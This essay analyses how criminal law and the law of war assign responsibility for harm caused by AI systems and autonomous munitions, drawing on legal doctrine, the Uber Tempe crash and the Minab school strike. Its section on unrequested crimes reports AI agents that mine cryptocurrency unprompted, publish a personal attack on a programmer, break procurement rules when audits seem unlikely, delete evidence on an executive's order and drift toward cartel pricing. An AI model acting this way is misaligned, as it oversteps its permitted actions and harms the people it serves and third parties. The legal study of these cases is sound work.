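Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 text that many American states have drawn on, a person is guilty of a crime only if their conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something the law demands. Reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep do not count as voluntary acts (Abbott and Sarch, 2019, *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*).

The word "includes" makes this requirement easy to meet for people who use machines. The operator performed a voluntary act by launching the munition, even though nobody performed one when it dived. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in 1956 in the case of Emil Decina, who knew he was prone to seizures, had one while driving and killed four children. Although the seizure was involuntary, the court upheld the charge because he had chosen to drive.

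Mens rea is usually harder to prove. The Model Penal Code has four levels of it:

| Level | What the prosecutor must prove | How the test director might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's aim was to cause the death | Wants to kill the farmer |
| Knowledge | The person was practically certain that the death would follow | Knows that the farmer's vehicle is the only one the munition will find |
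| Recklessness | The person was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk, and took it | Has read that the munition often attacks farm vehicles, and flies it to please the customers |
| Negligence | The person was unaware of such a risk, but a reasonable person would have noticed it | Never asks whether farmers use the range |

Under the Code, a killing at either of the top two levels is murder, a reckless killing is manslaughter, and a negligent killing is the lesser crime of negligent homicide. Criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is more than the carelessness for which a person might owe compensation.

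English courts judge what a negligent person could have foreseen by what that person knew at the time. Honey Rose, an optometrist, did not look properly at images that showed swelling at the back of a boy's eyes, and the boy died some months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction in 2017 because the risk of death would have been obvious only to someone who had looked at the images. By that reasoning, a test director who never opened the report on farm vehicles might escape conviction where one who had skimmed it would not. This is nearly the opposite of the moral verdict on John, whose ignorance was his own fault because he threw away the treadmill's instructions.

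Punishment also presupposes a person. Abbott and Sarch use H. L. A. Hart's definition, under which a legal authority imposes something "normally considered unpleasant" on an offender for an offence. Most theorists add that the state must not punish anyone more than they deserve. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that American federal criminal law applies to legal persons, that AI has no such status, and that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes to prevent it from gaining that status. Charges against the munition would therefore fail before trial, without anyone examining its software.

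### Finding a human defendant

A prosecutor can take the questions in this order:

1. Which offences cover the harm, and what mental element does each require?
2. Who did something voluntary that helped to cause it, or failed to do something the law required?
3. Did any of these people intend the harm, or know that it would happen?
4. If not, was any of them aware of a substantial and unjustified risk?
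5. If not, should any of them have been aware of it, and was the failure gross?
6. Was anyone committing another crime at the time, so that the law makes them liable for its unexpected results too?
7. Can the prosecutor attribute an offence to a company?

If the answer to every question is no, nobody is guilty of a crime, though somebody may still owe the families compensation. The easiest mistake is to stop after the third question because nobody intended the harm.

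The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed the best-known classification of the possible answers in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). His three models are perpetration via another, natural and probable consequences, and direct liability of the machine.

The first model treats the machine as an innocent instrument. If an adult sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs, the adult commits the crime through the child. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook 2026) gives the old English case of Saunders, who handed his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave some to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder. A test director who used the munition to kill the farmer would likewise be a murderer. Abbott and Sarch add that if the machine is only a tool, prosecutors don't need the doctrine and can charge its user directly. Either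 way, somebody must have intended the harm or known that it would happen.

Hallevy's second model covers two situations. In one, a programmer or user was negligent but had no criminal purpose. In the other, someone used the machine to commit one crime and it committed another, as when a thief's drone kills a passer-by. Abbott and Sarch object to calling this model "natural and probable consequences", because that doctrine normally concerns accomplices. Under it, if A helps B to steal and B foreseeably commits murder as well, A is also guilty of the murder. The careless programmer is not an accomplice, and ordinary offences of recklessness and negligence already apply.

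The rules for the thief vary by country. Krook writes that a user whose AI commits a larger crime of the same kind is liable if the user foresaw that this might happen. This was the English rule until 2016, when the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee*. A jury may now treat foresight as evidence that an accomplice intended to help with the further crime, but foresight alone is not enough. The felony murder rule in many American states goes further than the old English rule in one respect, because a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack can be guilty of murder even though the death was unforeseeable. Abbott and Sarch suggest a similar offence for people who cause unexpected harm while using AI for a crime, such as hackers whose program steals currency and accidentally shuts down a power grid.

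The outcome for the test director probably depends on the fourth and fifth questions. The munition is much less reliable where farm vehicles greatly outnumber armoured ones, and impressing customers is a poor reason to take that risk. The director was reckless if they understood this. If they saw tractors at work and did not ask how the munition would classify them, they were at least negligent, and a jury could well find them grossly negligent.

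The engineers are less likely to be criminally liable. If they reported the test conditions honestly, they could reasonably expect the director to keep the munition away from farms. If they hid the conditions to win a contract, they knew that users would underestimate the danger, which is strong evidence of recklessness.

As with moral blame, it is normally enough that the type of harm was foreseeable, but some harms are of a type that no one could reasonably foresee. Abbott and Sarch imagine two expert programmers who contribute code to a self-driving car. Each contribution is sound, but together they make the car steer at people in striped shirts. If no reasonable programmer could have anticipated this, neither is guilty.

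### Charging the company

Companies are legal persons, so they can stand trial, but a company has no mind for a jury to assess. American federal courts solve this by attributing to the company any crime an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The traditional British rule, which Krook describes, is narrower and attributes only the crimes of the few senior people who represent the company's "controlling mind and will".

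The British rule made large companies hard to convict. The prosecution of the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* collapsed in 1990 because the evidence did not show that any sufficiently senior person was guilty of manslaughter. Parliament responded in 2007 by creating the offence of corporate manslaughter, which is based on how a company organised its activities. A company can be convicted for a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part, even if no single manager is guilty. The munition's maker could commit this offence if its managers had set up no procedure for keeping farmers off the range.

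Abbott and Sarch think the law should leave some small faults unpunished. If every lapse of attention and every failure to question a colleague were a crime, investigators could almost always find someone to charge after a machine caused harm, but they would have to search through the working lives of everyone involved. This is a good reason to prosecute the company when several minor mistakes combine into a serious one.

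### Convicting the machine by legal fiction

Hallevy's third model holds the machine itself liable, rather than the people behind it. He argues that nothing should prevent a court from convicting a machine that meets the external and internal elements of an offence, and he sees no substantive legal difference between this and convicting a company. In *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, he maintains that all three models fit within the current definitions of criminal law. That is hard to accept for the third, since legislatures have made companies, but not machines, legal persons.

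Abbott and Sarch ask whether legislatures should make AI punishable under criminal law. They focus on "Hard AI Crime", their term for cases in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person, but no identifiable human is criminally culpable. In one example, a program buys class materials for Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die, even though its programmers and the university had taken reasonable care.

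They think convicting the program could have two benefits. If the state destroyed it, its owner would lose money, which would encourage other owners and developers to be more careful. A conviction would also express official condemnation of what happened to the victims. To convict, the court would have to establish a guilty mind or find some way to do without one, and they consider three possibilities.

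A court could attribute people's mental states to the machine, as courts do with companies. This would not work for a Hard AI Crime, which by definition involves no guilty person whose mental state the court could attribute.

A legislature could create strict liability offences for machines, so that no mental element would have to be proved. It would still have to address the requirement of a voluntary act, perhaps by giving machines a legal duty to avoid certain harms and punishing failures to meet that duty. Strict liability is unjust to people because it condemns the innocent, but Abbott and Sarch see no such injustice to a machine that has no experiences.

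The most ambitious possibility is to define intention for machines. Abbott and Sarch borrow from Bratman the idea that someone who intends a result adjusts their conduct to make it more likely. A court could ask whether a car was monitoring the street for ways to hit a pedestrian and steering accordingly. The munition would meet this test for intending to hit the farm vehicle, because it would have followed if the farmer had swerved. But a heat-seeking missile from the 1950s would also meet it, so the test seems too broad to justify putting a machine on trial.

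Abbott and Sarch's separate requirement of culpability therefore matters. A machine would be culpable if it could take account of human interests and legal requirements but behaved as if it had not given them proper weight. The munition is not culpable, since nobody built it to consider anyone's interests. Awkwardly, this means a manufacturer could protect its product from conviction by leaving that ability out.

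In the end, Abbott and Sarch reject punishment for machines. Courts would need expensive expert evidence about software, and convictions without real fault could weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses. Machines would also need some form of legal personality, which might begin with only duties and gradually come to include rights, as Abbott and Sarch think happened with American companies. Krook questions what a court would punish in practice. If it shut down one copy of a language model, the user could open a new chat and do the same thing again. If it shut down the whole model, it would also punish all the copies that had done nothing wrong.

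Deterrence does not require treating a machine as guilty, since the law could fine its owner directly. Mukherjee and Chang propose a better use for evidence about what goals a machine pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. They would treat it as evidence about the people who made those design choices.

### Crimes that nobody asked for

In 2015 an art project called Random Darknet Shopper gave a program $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace, where the program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases but later returned everything except the drugs. The artists could easily have foreseen that the program would buy drugs. Four years later, Abbott and Sarch still knew of no high-profile Hard AI Crime.

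Software agents have made such cases easier to find. Krook cites an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during its training, without being prompted to and though the task did not require it. Another agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Not all such conduct is criminal. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) distinguishes between behaviour that is merely deviant, meaning that it departs from what people expect of the system, behaviour that breaks some legal rule, and behaviour that breaks the criminal law. The attack on the programmer was deviant and perhaps defamatory, but defamation is a crime only in some countries. A 2009 Act abolished the offence in England and Wales, while Canada still has one.

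In Krook's main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register the company and run the meetings. Krook finds that neither the user nor the developer is liable, because neither intended or foresaw the crime. The people the agent hired are innocent unless they knew what they were taking part in. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, whoever uses innocent people to commit a crime is normally liable for it, but here a machine used them, and its user had given it a lawful instruction.

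Krook assesses the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 results, one is a clear case of liability, ten depend on the facts and nine involve no liability. This count makes the responsibility gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario, and because other parties may still be liable when one is not.

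The gap also varies with the offence, and may be larger when an agent causes financial loss than when it kills someone. Killing through recklessness or gross negligence is a crime in most legal systems, so a careless user of a lethal machine risks prosecution. Fraud, theft and insider dealing usually require dishonesty, knowledge or intent, which a careless user lacks. Price-fixing raises the same problem. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that pricing agents built on language models can drift towards cartel-like prices by themselves, and that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to them in the traditional sense.

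The more often agents misbehave, the harder it becomes to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing agents for a simulated company. Their instructions were to watch costs, and a regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. With no other pressure, ten of the twelve models always obeyed the regulation. When the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five still obeyed every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. Managers' requests to save money also caused many violations.

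These simulated breaches of a regulation were not crimes, but they matter to criminal law. Some of the models weighed a weak threat against the benefit of breaking the rule, which makes deterring machines look even less promising. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) similarly argues that sanctions would fail against an AI that was told to maximize profit within the law and became very good at finding loopholes. The agents' logs could also serve as evidence. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agents mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning. A manager who has read such a log and leaves the agent running is aware of the risk, which is the mental element of recklessness.

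Foreseeing that an agent might break some law or other is still not enough for criminal liability. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put their task ahead of legal limits, so everyone who uses one now has a general warning. But that warning does not suggest any particular precaution, whereas an owner who knows that a trading agent might use inside information can block its access to confidential files. Abbott and Sarch oppose making it a crime to develop a system that could foreseeably cause some serious harm, because most early developers of the internet would have been guilty of it.

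Responsibility is much simpler to assign when a person asked for the harmful act. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models as agents monitoring staff messages at a fictional company. The chief executive hinted that he had dealt with a whistleblower "permanently" and ordered the agent to delete the victim's messages, including a call for help. The models did so in 105 of 160 runs, though four of them, including GPT-5.2, never did. This behaviour is alarming, but it leaves no gap in criminal responsibility, because the chief executive ordered the destruction of evidence and would be guilty of it whether the agent was his tool or his innocent instrument.

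For crimes that nobody intended, Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired helpers where the risk is common knowledge. A court could then convict someone who gave a lawful instruction and supervised the agent with care. Abbott and Sarch have a better proposal, in which the law would name a "Responsible Person" for each AI system, with duties to supervise it. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer by default. The Responsible Person would commit a crime by recklessly or negligently failing in those duties, and so would answer for their own conduct.

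### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not prosecute anyone, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

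| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alarm and began to slow down |
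| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected Herzberg roughly 110 metres away. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and could not predict her path. It did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent braking for false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

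Vasquez had looked away from the road for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television programme, though her lawyers later said she was only listening to it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its drivers weakly. The drivers had worked in pairs until the company reduced them to one per car. The NTSB found that Uber had done too little about the tendency of people to lose attention when they supervise machines.

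In March 2019 the prosecutor Sheila Polk announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Her short letter did not explain why. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In Arizona, endangerment means *recklessly* exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. By pleading guilty to it, Vasquez admitted a more serious mental element than the original charge required, but the offence does not include causing a death. Because there was no trial, no jury decided whether her inattention was gross or how much of the fault was Uber's.

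Vasquez had the specific task of watching the road, and the danger of not doing so was obvious, so this was not a Hard AI Crime and nobody had to decide whether the car was guilty. The case against Uber was harder but not hopeless. Pedestrians who cross away from crossings are a foreseeable hazard. According to The Information, a manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn them about safety in the self-driving unit. An email like this can help to show that its recipients knew of a risk, but prosecutors would also have to connect the warning to the failures that killed Herzberg. The only person convicted was Vasquez, who had the least influence over the car's design.

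### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, someone who switches on the self-driving feature in a car that the government has authorised to drive itself becomes a "user-in-charge". They are then immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for other duties, such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car signals them to take over, the immunity ends after a set period, whether or not they have responded.

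Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or software developer, which has to ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a car falls short, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

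Criminal law does not treat the company as the driver, so the company is not automatically guilty of dangerous driving when its software drives dangerously. The Act's main offences for companies are giving the regulator false information about safety and withholding relevant information. These offences are more serious if they contribute to a death or serious injury. A named individual at the company can also be guilty. That individual resembles Abbott and Sarch's Responsible Person but has narrower criminal duties. If a harmful error was unforeseeable and the company had reported everything it knew, there may be no crime.

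The immunity depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services without safety drivers from spring 2026, and would bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Even then, the Act would not protect someone in Vasquez's position, because the immunity covers only cars that the government has authorised to drive without anyone monitoring the road, which excludes test cars with safety drivers.

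## Applying the law of war

In wartime, soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, and they do not always break the law when they kill civilians. The six deaths therefore prove less than they would on a test range. A lawyer would take five questions in order:

1. Did the attack break a rule of international humanitarian law?
2. Who planned it or decided on it?
3. Did any of these people commit a war crime?
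4. If a subordinate committed one, is a superior liable too?
5. Is the state responsible?

An attack can break a rule without anyone committing a war crime, and the state can be responsible when no individual is guilty. "It was a mistake" is mainly an answer to the third question, although governments often use it to answer all five.

### The rules on attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

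The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, and the farm vehicle was not one. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks this rule. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the obligation as objective, meaning that the target must really be military, but notes that the United States treats a reasonable, good-faith belief as enough. The attack was therefore unlawful on the objective view, but on the American view it was unlawful only if the commander's belief was unreasonable.

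The Protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A munition that is right 99 times in 100 does not fit that description. But where farm vehicles outnumber armoured ones by fifty to one, about 36% of its attacks would hit farm vehicles, and those attacks could plausibly be called indiscriminate. Using the munition there could therefore be unlawful, even though using it in an empty desert could be lawful.

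If attackers are in doubt about whether something normally used by civilians has a military use, they must presume that it does not. A gunner who is unsure can hold fire, but when an autonomous munition attacks anything that scores above a threshold, whoever set the threshold decided in advance how much doubt the army would accept.

The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The actual outcome is not part of the test. If each misidentification kills six people, the expected number of civilian deaths per attack is 0.06 at the maker's error rate and about 2.1 at the rate in the farming district. Lawyers usually apply the rule to civilians near a genuine target, and whether it also covers deaths from misidentification is less settled. There is a good case for counting them,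 because they are as foreseeable to a commander as deaths from the blast.

Article 57 sets out the duty of precaution. People who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. Diakonia, a Swedish humanitarian organisation, notes that the duty also appears in the ICRC's study of customary law.

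Unlike a soldier with a rifle, the munition's commander cannot verify the target just before firing, because nobody knows at launch which vehicle the munition will attack. Any verification has to happen earlier, when people can check the area for farm traffic, ask how the maker tested the munition, shorten the search or choose another weapon. A commander who did none of this when it was feasible would have broken Article 57 even if the munition had happened to hit a tank.

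### Who planned or decided

The commander who approved the launch clearly decided on the attack. An operator who only carried out the order may not have decided on it, but the Protocol also requires an attack to be stopped if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If the munition sent back video and could be recalled, the operator had to watch for signs that the target was not military.

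A failure to call off an attack is hard to prosecute. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a hypothetical weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians while its operator fails to intervene. The operator may have foreseen the danger and let the attack continue, or may never have noticed it. In both cases, launching the weapon was an act, but the operator had no reason at that point to expect an attack on a bus. The later failure to stop the weapon was an omission, and the drafters of the International Criminal Court's statute left out a general rule on when omissions are crimes.

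The engineers who chose the training images and the threshold largely determined what the munition would hit, but they did not plan this attack, so Article 57 does not apply well to them. The law addresses their work mainly through the review that a state must carry out before it adopts a weapon.

### Intent and knowledge

Article 25 of the *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, gives the court jurisdiction only over human beings. Its prosecutors therefore cannot charge the munition or the company that made it. A person can be guilty of committing a crime, alone or through someone else, or of ordering it or helping with it. A helper normally has to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which excludes an engineer who only wants to sell a product.

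The difficulty in establishing criminal responsibility for harm done by an autonomous system is mens rea, and rarely causation. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog describes an officer who activates an autonomous system, which malfunctions and fires into a group of civilians. The system would not have fired if the officer had not activated it, so the causal link is clearer than it would be with a human subordinate.

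Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it, or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's appeal judges held in 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, that this phrase requires virtual certainty. Awareness of a serious risk is not enough, so recklessness does not satisfy Article 30.

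The most relevant war crime in the Statute is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. A commander who sincerely believed that the munition would hit armour did not intend to attack civilians. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence when it removes the mental element, and the article does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable.

Oddly, a test director who ignored farm traffic in peacetime could go to prison for manslaughter, while a commander who did the same in war would probably be acquitted in The Hague. But the acquittal would not prevent a national court or court martial from trying the commander for a lesser offence.

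### Whether "wilfully" includes recklessness

Article 85 of Additional Protocol I instead uses the word "wilfully". Under that article, it is a grave breach, and so a war crime, to wilfully make civilians the object of an attack that kills or seriously injures them. The ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets "wilfully" as including recklessness, which it describes as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it, but not ordinary negligence.

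In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Akshaya Kumar of Human Rights Watch (2026) collects support for reading "wilfully" to include recklessness. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of someone who shells a town and takes a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians without wanting them dead. Kumar acknowledges that experts do not all agree and that the US military generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately.

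The tribunal's statement is good authority on the meaning of the word, but Galić is a weak precedent for honest misidentifications. Stanislav Galić commanded troops who sniped at and shelled the people of Sarajevo for nearly two years, so the judges had ample evidence that the attacks were deliberate. The defence can also argue from the structure of Article 85, which has a separate provision on indiscriminate attacks that requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive harm. If recklessness were enough under the provision on attacking civilians, a prosecutor could often avoid proving this knowledge.

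Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021) examines whether a lower form of intent could close the gap for attacks that use autonomy or AI. One candidate is *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental criminal law, which applies when a person foresees a harm as possible and goes ahead, accepting that it may happen. Under this standard, an indiscriminate attack might count as an attack on civilians. But according to *New publication*, the Asser Institute's summary of the article, even this standard would not be met in most scenarios, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people perceive and think about risks.

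That is convincing about an operator, who cannot accept a risk that the system did not show, but less so about a commander who has a test report. A commander who knew how much farm traffic there was, understood that more than a third of attacks there could go wrong, and launched anyway with no urgent need would be reckless. That commander would be guilty if "wilfully" includes recklessness, but probably not under the Rome Statute. A commander who carelessly relied on the "one in 100" figure would be negligent at most, and not guilty under either standard.

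### What a known error rate proves

The army planned to use the munition many times, although defence lawyers will say that the operator could not have known this attack would go wrong. The table extends the earlier 100-attack calculation to different people, using invented numbers of attacks, and adds the error rate in the farming district.

| Person or office | Attacks they decide on or supply | Chance of at least one error at 1% | Chance at 36% |
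|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 | 1% | 36% |
| Commander | 20 | 18% | Over 99% |
| General staff | 100 | 63% | Over 99% |
| Procurement office | 500 | 99.3% | Over 99% |

The procurement office can be virtually certain that at least one of the munitions it buys will hit the wrong target, and should expect about five such errors in 500 attacks. Does it then know that attacks on civilians will occur "in the ordinary course of events"?

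The argument that it does starts from the fact that the law does not require an attacker to know who the victims will be. If a man gives away 500 bottles of wine knowing that five contain poison, he intends to poison people in the sense of Article 30, even though he was 99% sure that any given bottle was safe. It would be strange if he could avoid liability by having the court assess each bottle separately.

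The poisoner, however, has no lawful reason to hand out the bad bottles and could have removed them, whereas an army cannot tell in advance which attacks will fail. It can be just as certain that in a long war some artillery shells will go astray and tired soldiers will sometimes shoot the wrong person. If such certainty were enough, every general staff that fought a lawful war would be guilty of attacking civilians. The crime also requires a person to direct an attack against civilians, and someone who expects a few errors in a campaign is not aware that the target of any particular attack is civilian.

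The objections seem stronger where the misidentification rate is 1%. They weaken as the rate rises, because at some point the errors are no longer an unwelcome by-product of attacks on armour. In the farming district, once a commander has approved 11 attacks, the chance of at least one misidentification exceeds 99%. If that commander knows the figures and keeps approving attacks, a court could reasonably ask whether the attacks were directed at armour at all. Even then, prosecutors would have to prove that the commander understood the figures.

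The procurement office is the most certain that an error will occur, but it is the furthest from any attack. It buys munitions, perhaps for use in places without farms, and does not buy them to facilitate a crime. The operator is the closest to the attack but the least certain of an error. As a result, the people who could meet the knowledge requirement often do not meet the other requirements, and vice versa.

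The table also treats the attacks as independent, but copies of the same software share the same faults. If the munition misclassifies one model of tractor as armour, it may make no errors in one province and dozens in another.

*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, reports his view that a soldier who attacks civilians by mistake commits no war crime either. On this view, autonomous weapons would be a concern only if they left a larger accountability gap than human soldiers do. The comparison is fair for one attack, but a munition's mistake may come from a fault in every copy, so it can reveal more about later attacks than one soldier's mistake does. A commander who reads the incident report on the first farm vehicle and then launches another munition in the same district therefore has much less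 of an excuse.

Real error rates are hard to find. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the Maven Smart System, an American program that helps select targets, identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and people can discard a wrong label before anyone fires, so they do not mean that 40% of attacks hit the wrong target.

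### Why the munition is not a subordinate

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they neither ordered nor wanted. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, a military commander is liable if troops under their effective control commit crimes that the commander knew or "should have known" about but did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control the troops properly. "Should have known" is a lower standard than Article 30 sets, so Article 28 looks like a solution to the problem of autonomous weapons.

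Command responsibility does not apply to an autonomous munition. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no mens rea. It also concerns "forces", which in this context are people. And it requires commanders to punish offenders or refer them for prosecution, but nobody can punish or prosecute a munition.

The commander is therefore the munition's user, as a gunner is the user of a gun. Article 28 still applies to the commander's relationship with the operator. If the operator had been deliberately launching munitions at farm traffic and the commander had ignored complaints, the commander could be guilty. If the operator honestly followed a reasonable order, the operator committed no crime for which the commander could answer.

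If states want to make the negligent use of autonomous weapons a crime, they would do better to define it directly, with a penalty suited to negligence, than to write a new treaty that extends command responsibility to machines by analogy with soldiers. The analogous test, that a commander "should have known that the weapon would attack civilians", simply describes the negligent use of a weapon.

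### Review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

A good review of the munition would go beyond the maker's average. The reviewer could ask for the test results for each type of vehicle and calculate the error rate for different mixes of vehicles. With the invented figures used earlier, keeping misidentifications below 5% would mean using the munition only where there were fewer than about 4.7 farm vehicles for every armoured one. The reviewer could approve the munition on that condition, and the army would then have to tell its commanders about it.

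States review their own weapons, few publish the results, and no outside body checks them. States should review a system again if further learning or a software update changes it substantially. It is unclear whether Article 36 covers software that recommends targets to people but does not fire anything. The phrase "means or method of warfare" is broad enough to include such software, and an attack based on a wrong recommendation can kill as many people as one that a machine carries out in error.

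If the state skipped the review, it broke its treaty obligation. That is not a war crime, but it would be good evidence that the state had not taken care.

### A state without a guilty soldier

Article 25 of the Rome Statute does not affect a state's responsibility when its armed forces breach its obligations. A state can be responsible without proof that a particular soldier had a guilty mind, unless the obligation itself includes a mental element. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it.

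The army therefore cannot avoid responsibility by showing that each officer made only a small mistake. If it could feasibly have collected information about farm traffic but did not, the state breached the duty of precaution, whichever office should have collected it.

Victims' families may have no right to reparation when everyone took reasonable care. On the strict view of distinction, the state still breached its obligations by attacking a civilian object and owes reparation, but on the American view a reasonable mistake is not a breach, so the families are owed nothing. Even when there has been a breach, they usually have no court where they can sue. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts.

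In *War Torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons will sometimes cause serious violations of humanitarian law that nobody intended or recklessly risked.
2. War crimes require a guilty individual, and punishing people for accidents would be unfair and would weaken the condemnation the term carries.
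3. States choose which weapons to buy and where to use them, so they can reduce the harm and should bear its cost.
4. International law should therefore recognise "war torts", serious violations for which the state must pay even if no individual is guilty.

She compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when accidents with machines led to the development of modern tort law.

One objection is that premise 4 largely describes the law of state responsibility that already exists. Crootof can reply that victims seldom benefit from that law and that a dedicated system with its own procedures would make it usable. But states that refuse to pay now may also refuse to join the system. The proposal may also fail to cover reasonable mistakes, because a war tort, as Crootof first defined it, requires a violation. In 2022 she widened the proposal to include civilian harm from lawful attacks, which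 would help more victims but cost armies much more.

Critics of financial liability also worry that rich states would treat it as a fee for killing. Suppose a state owed $1 million for each death and each error killed six people. At the maker's error rate, the expected bill would be $60,000 per attack, which an army might add to the price of the munition. In the farming district, it would be about $2.1 million, and the finance ministry would soon question the munition's use there. So the payments could deter an army from the worst uses of the weapon, even if they did not deter it from others.

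Compensation would not satisfy people who want someone punished. Human Rights Watch's *The Lack of Accountability for Killer Robots* (2015) warned that even a successful claim might fail to deter future harm or give victims retributive justice. This is a reason to keep war crimes trials for the guilty, but a weak reason to refuse compensation where nobody is guilty.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The weapons were apparently Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to coordinates that people give them, so no autonomous weapon selected the school. The case tests how the law deals with a target chosen by people who may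 have relied on software.

According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike on the school and that the cause was outdated intelligence. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as military. In September, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The US government rejected the mission's report and had not formally accepted responsibility.

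The role of AI is much less certain. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior American officials said Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons, but they were describing the whole campaign. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame for this strike. It added that Anthropic's model Claude, which worked with Maven, did not directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people for the strike.

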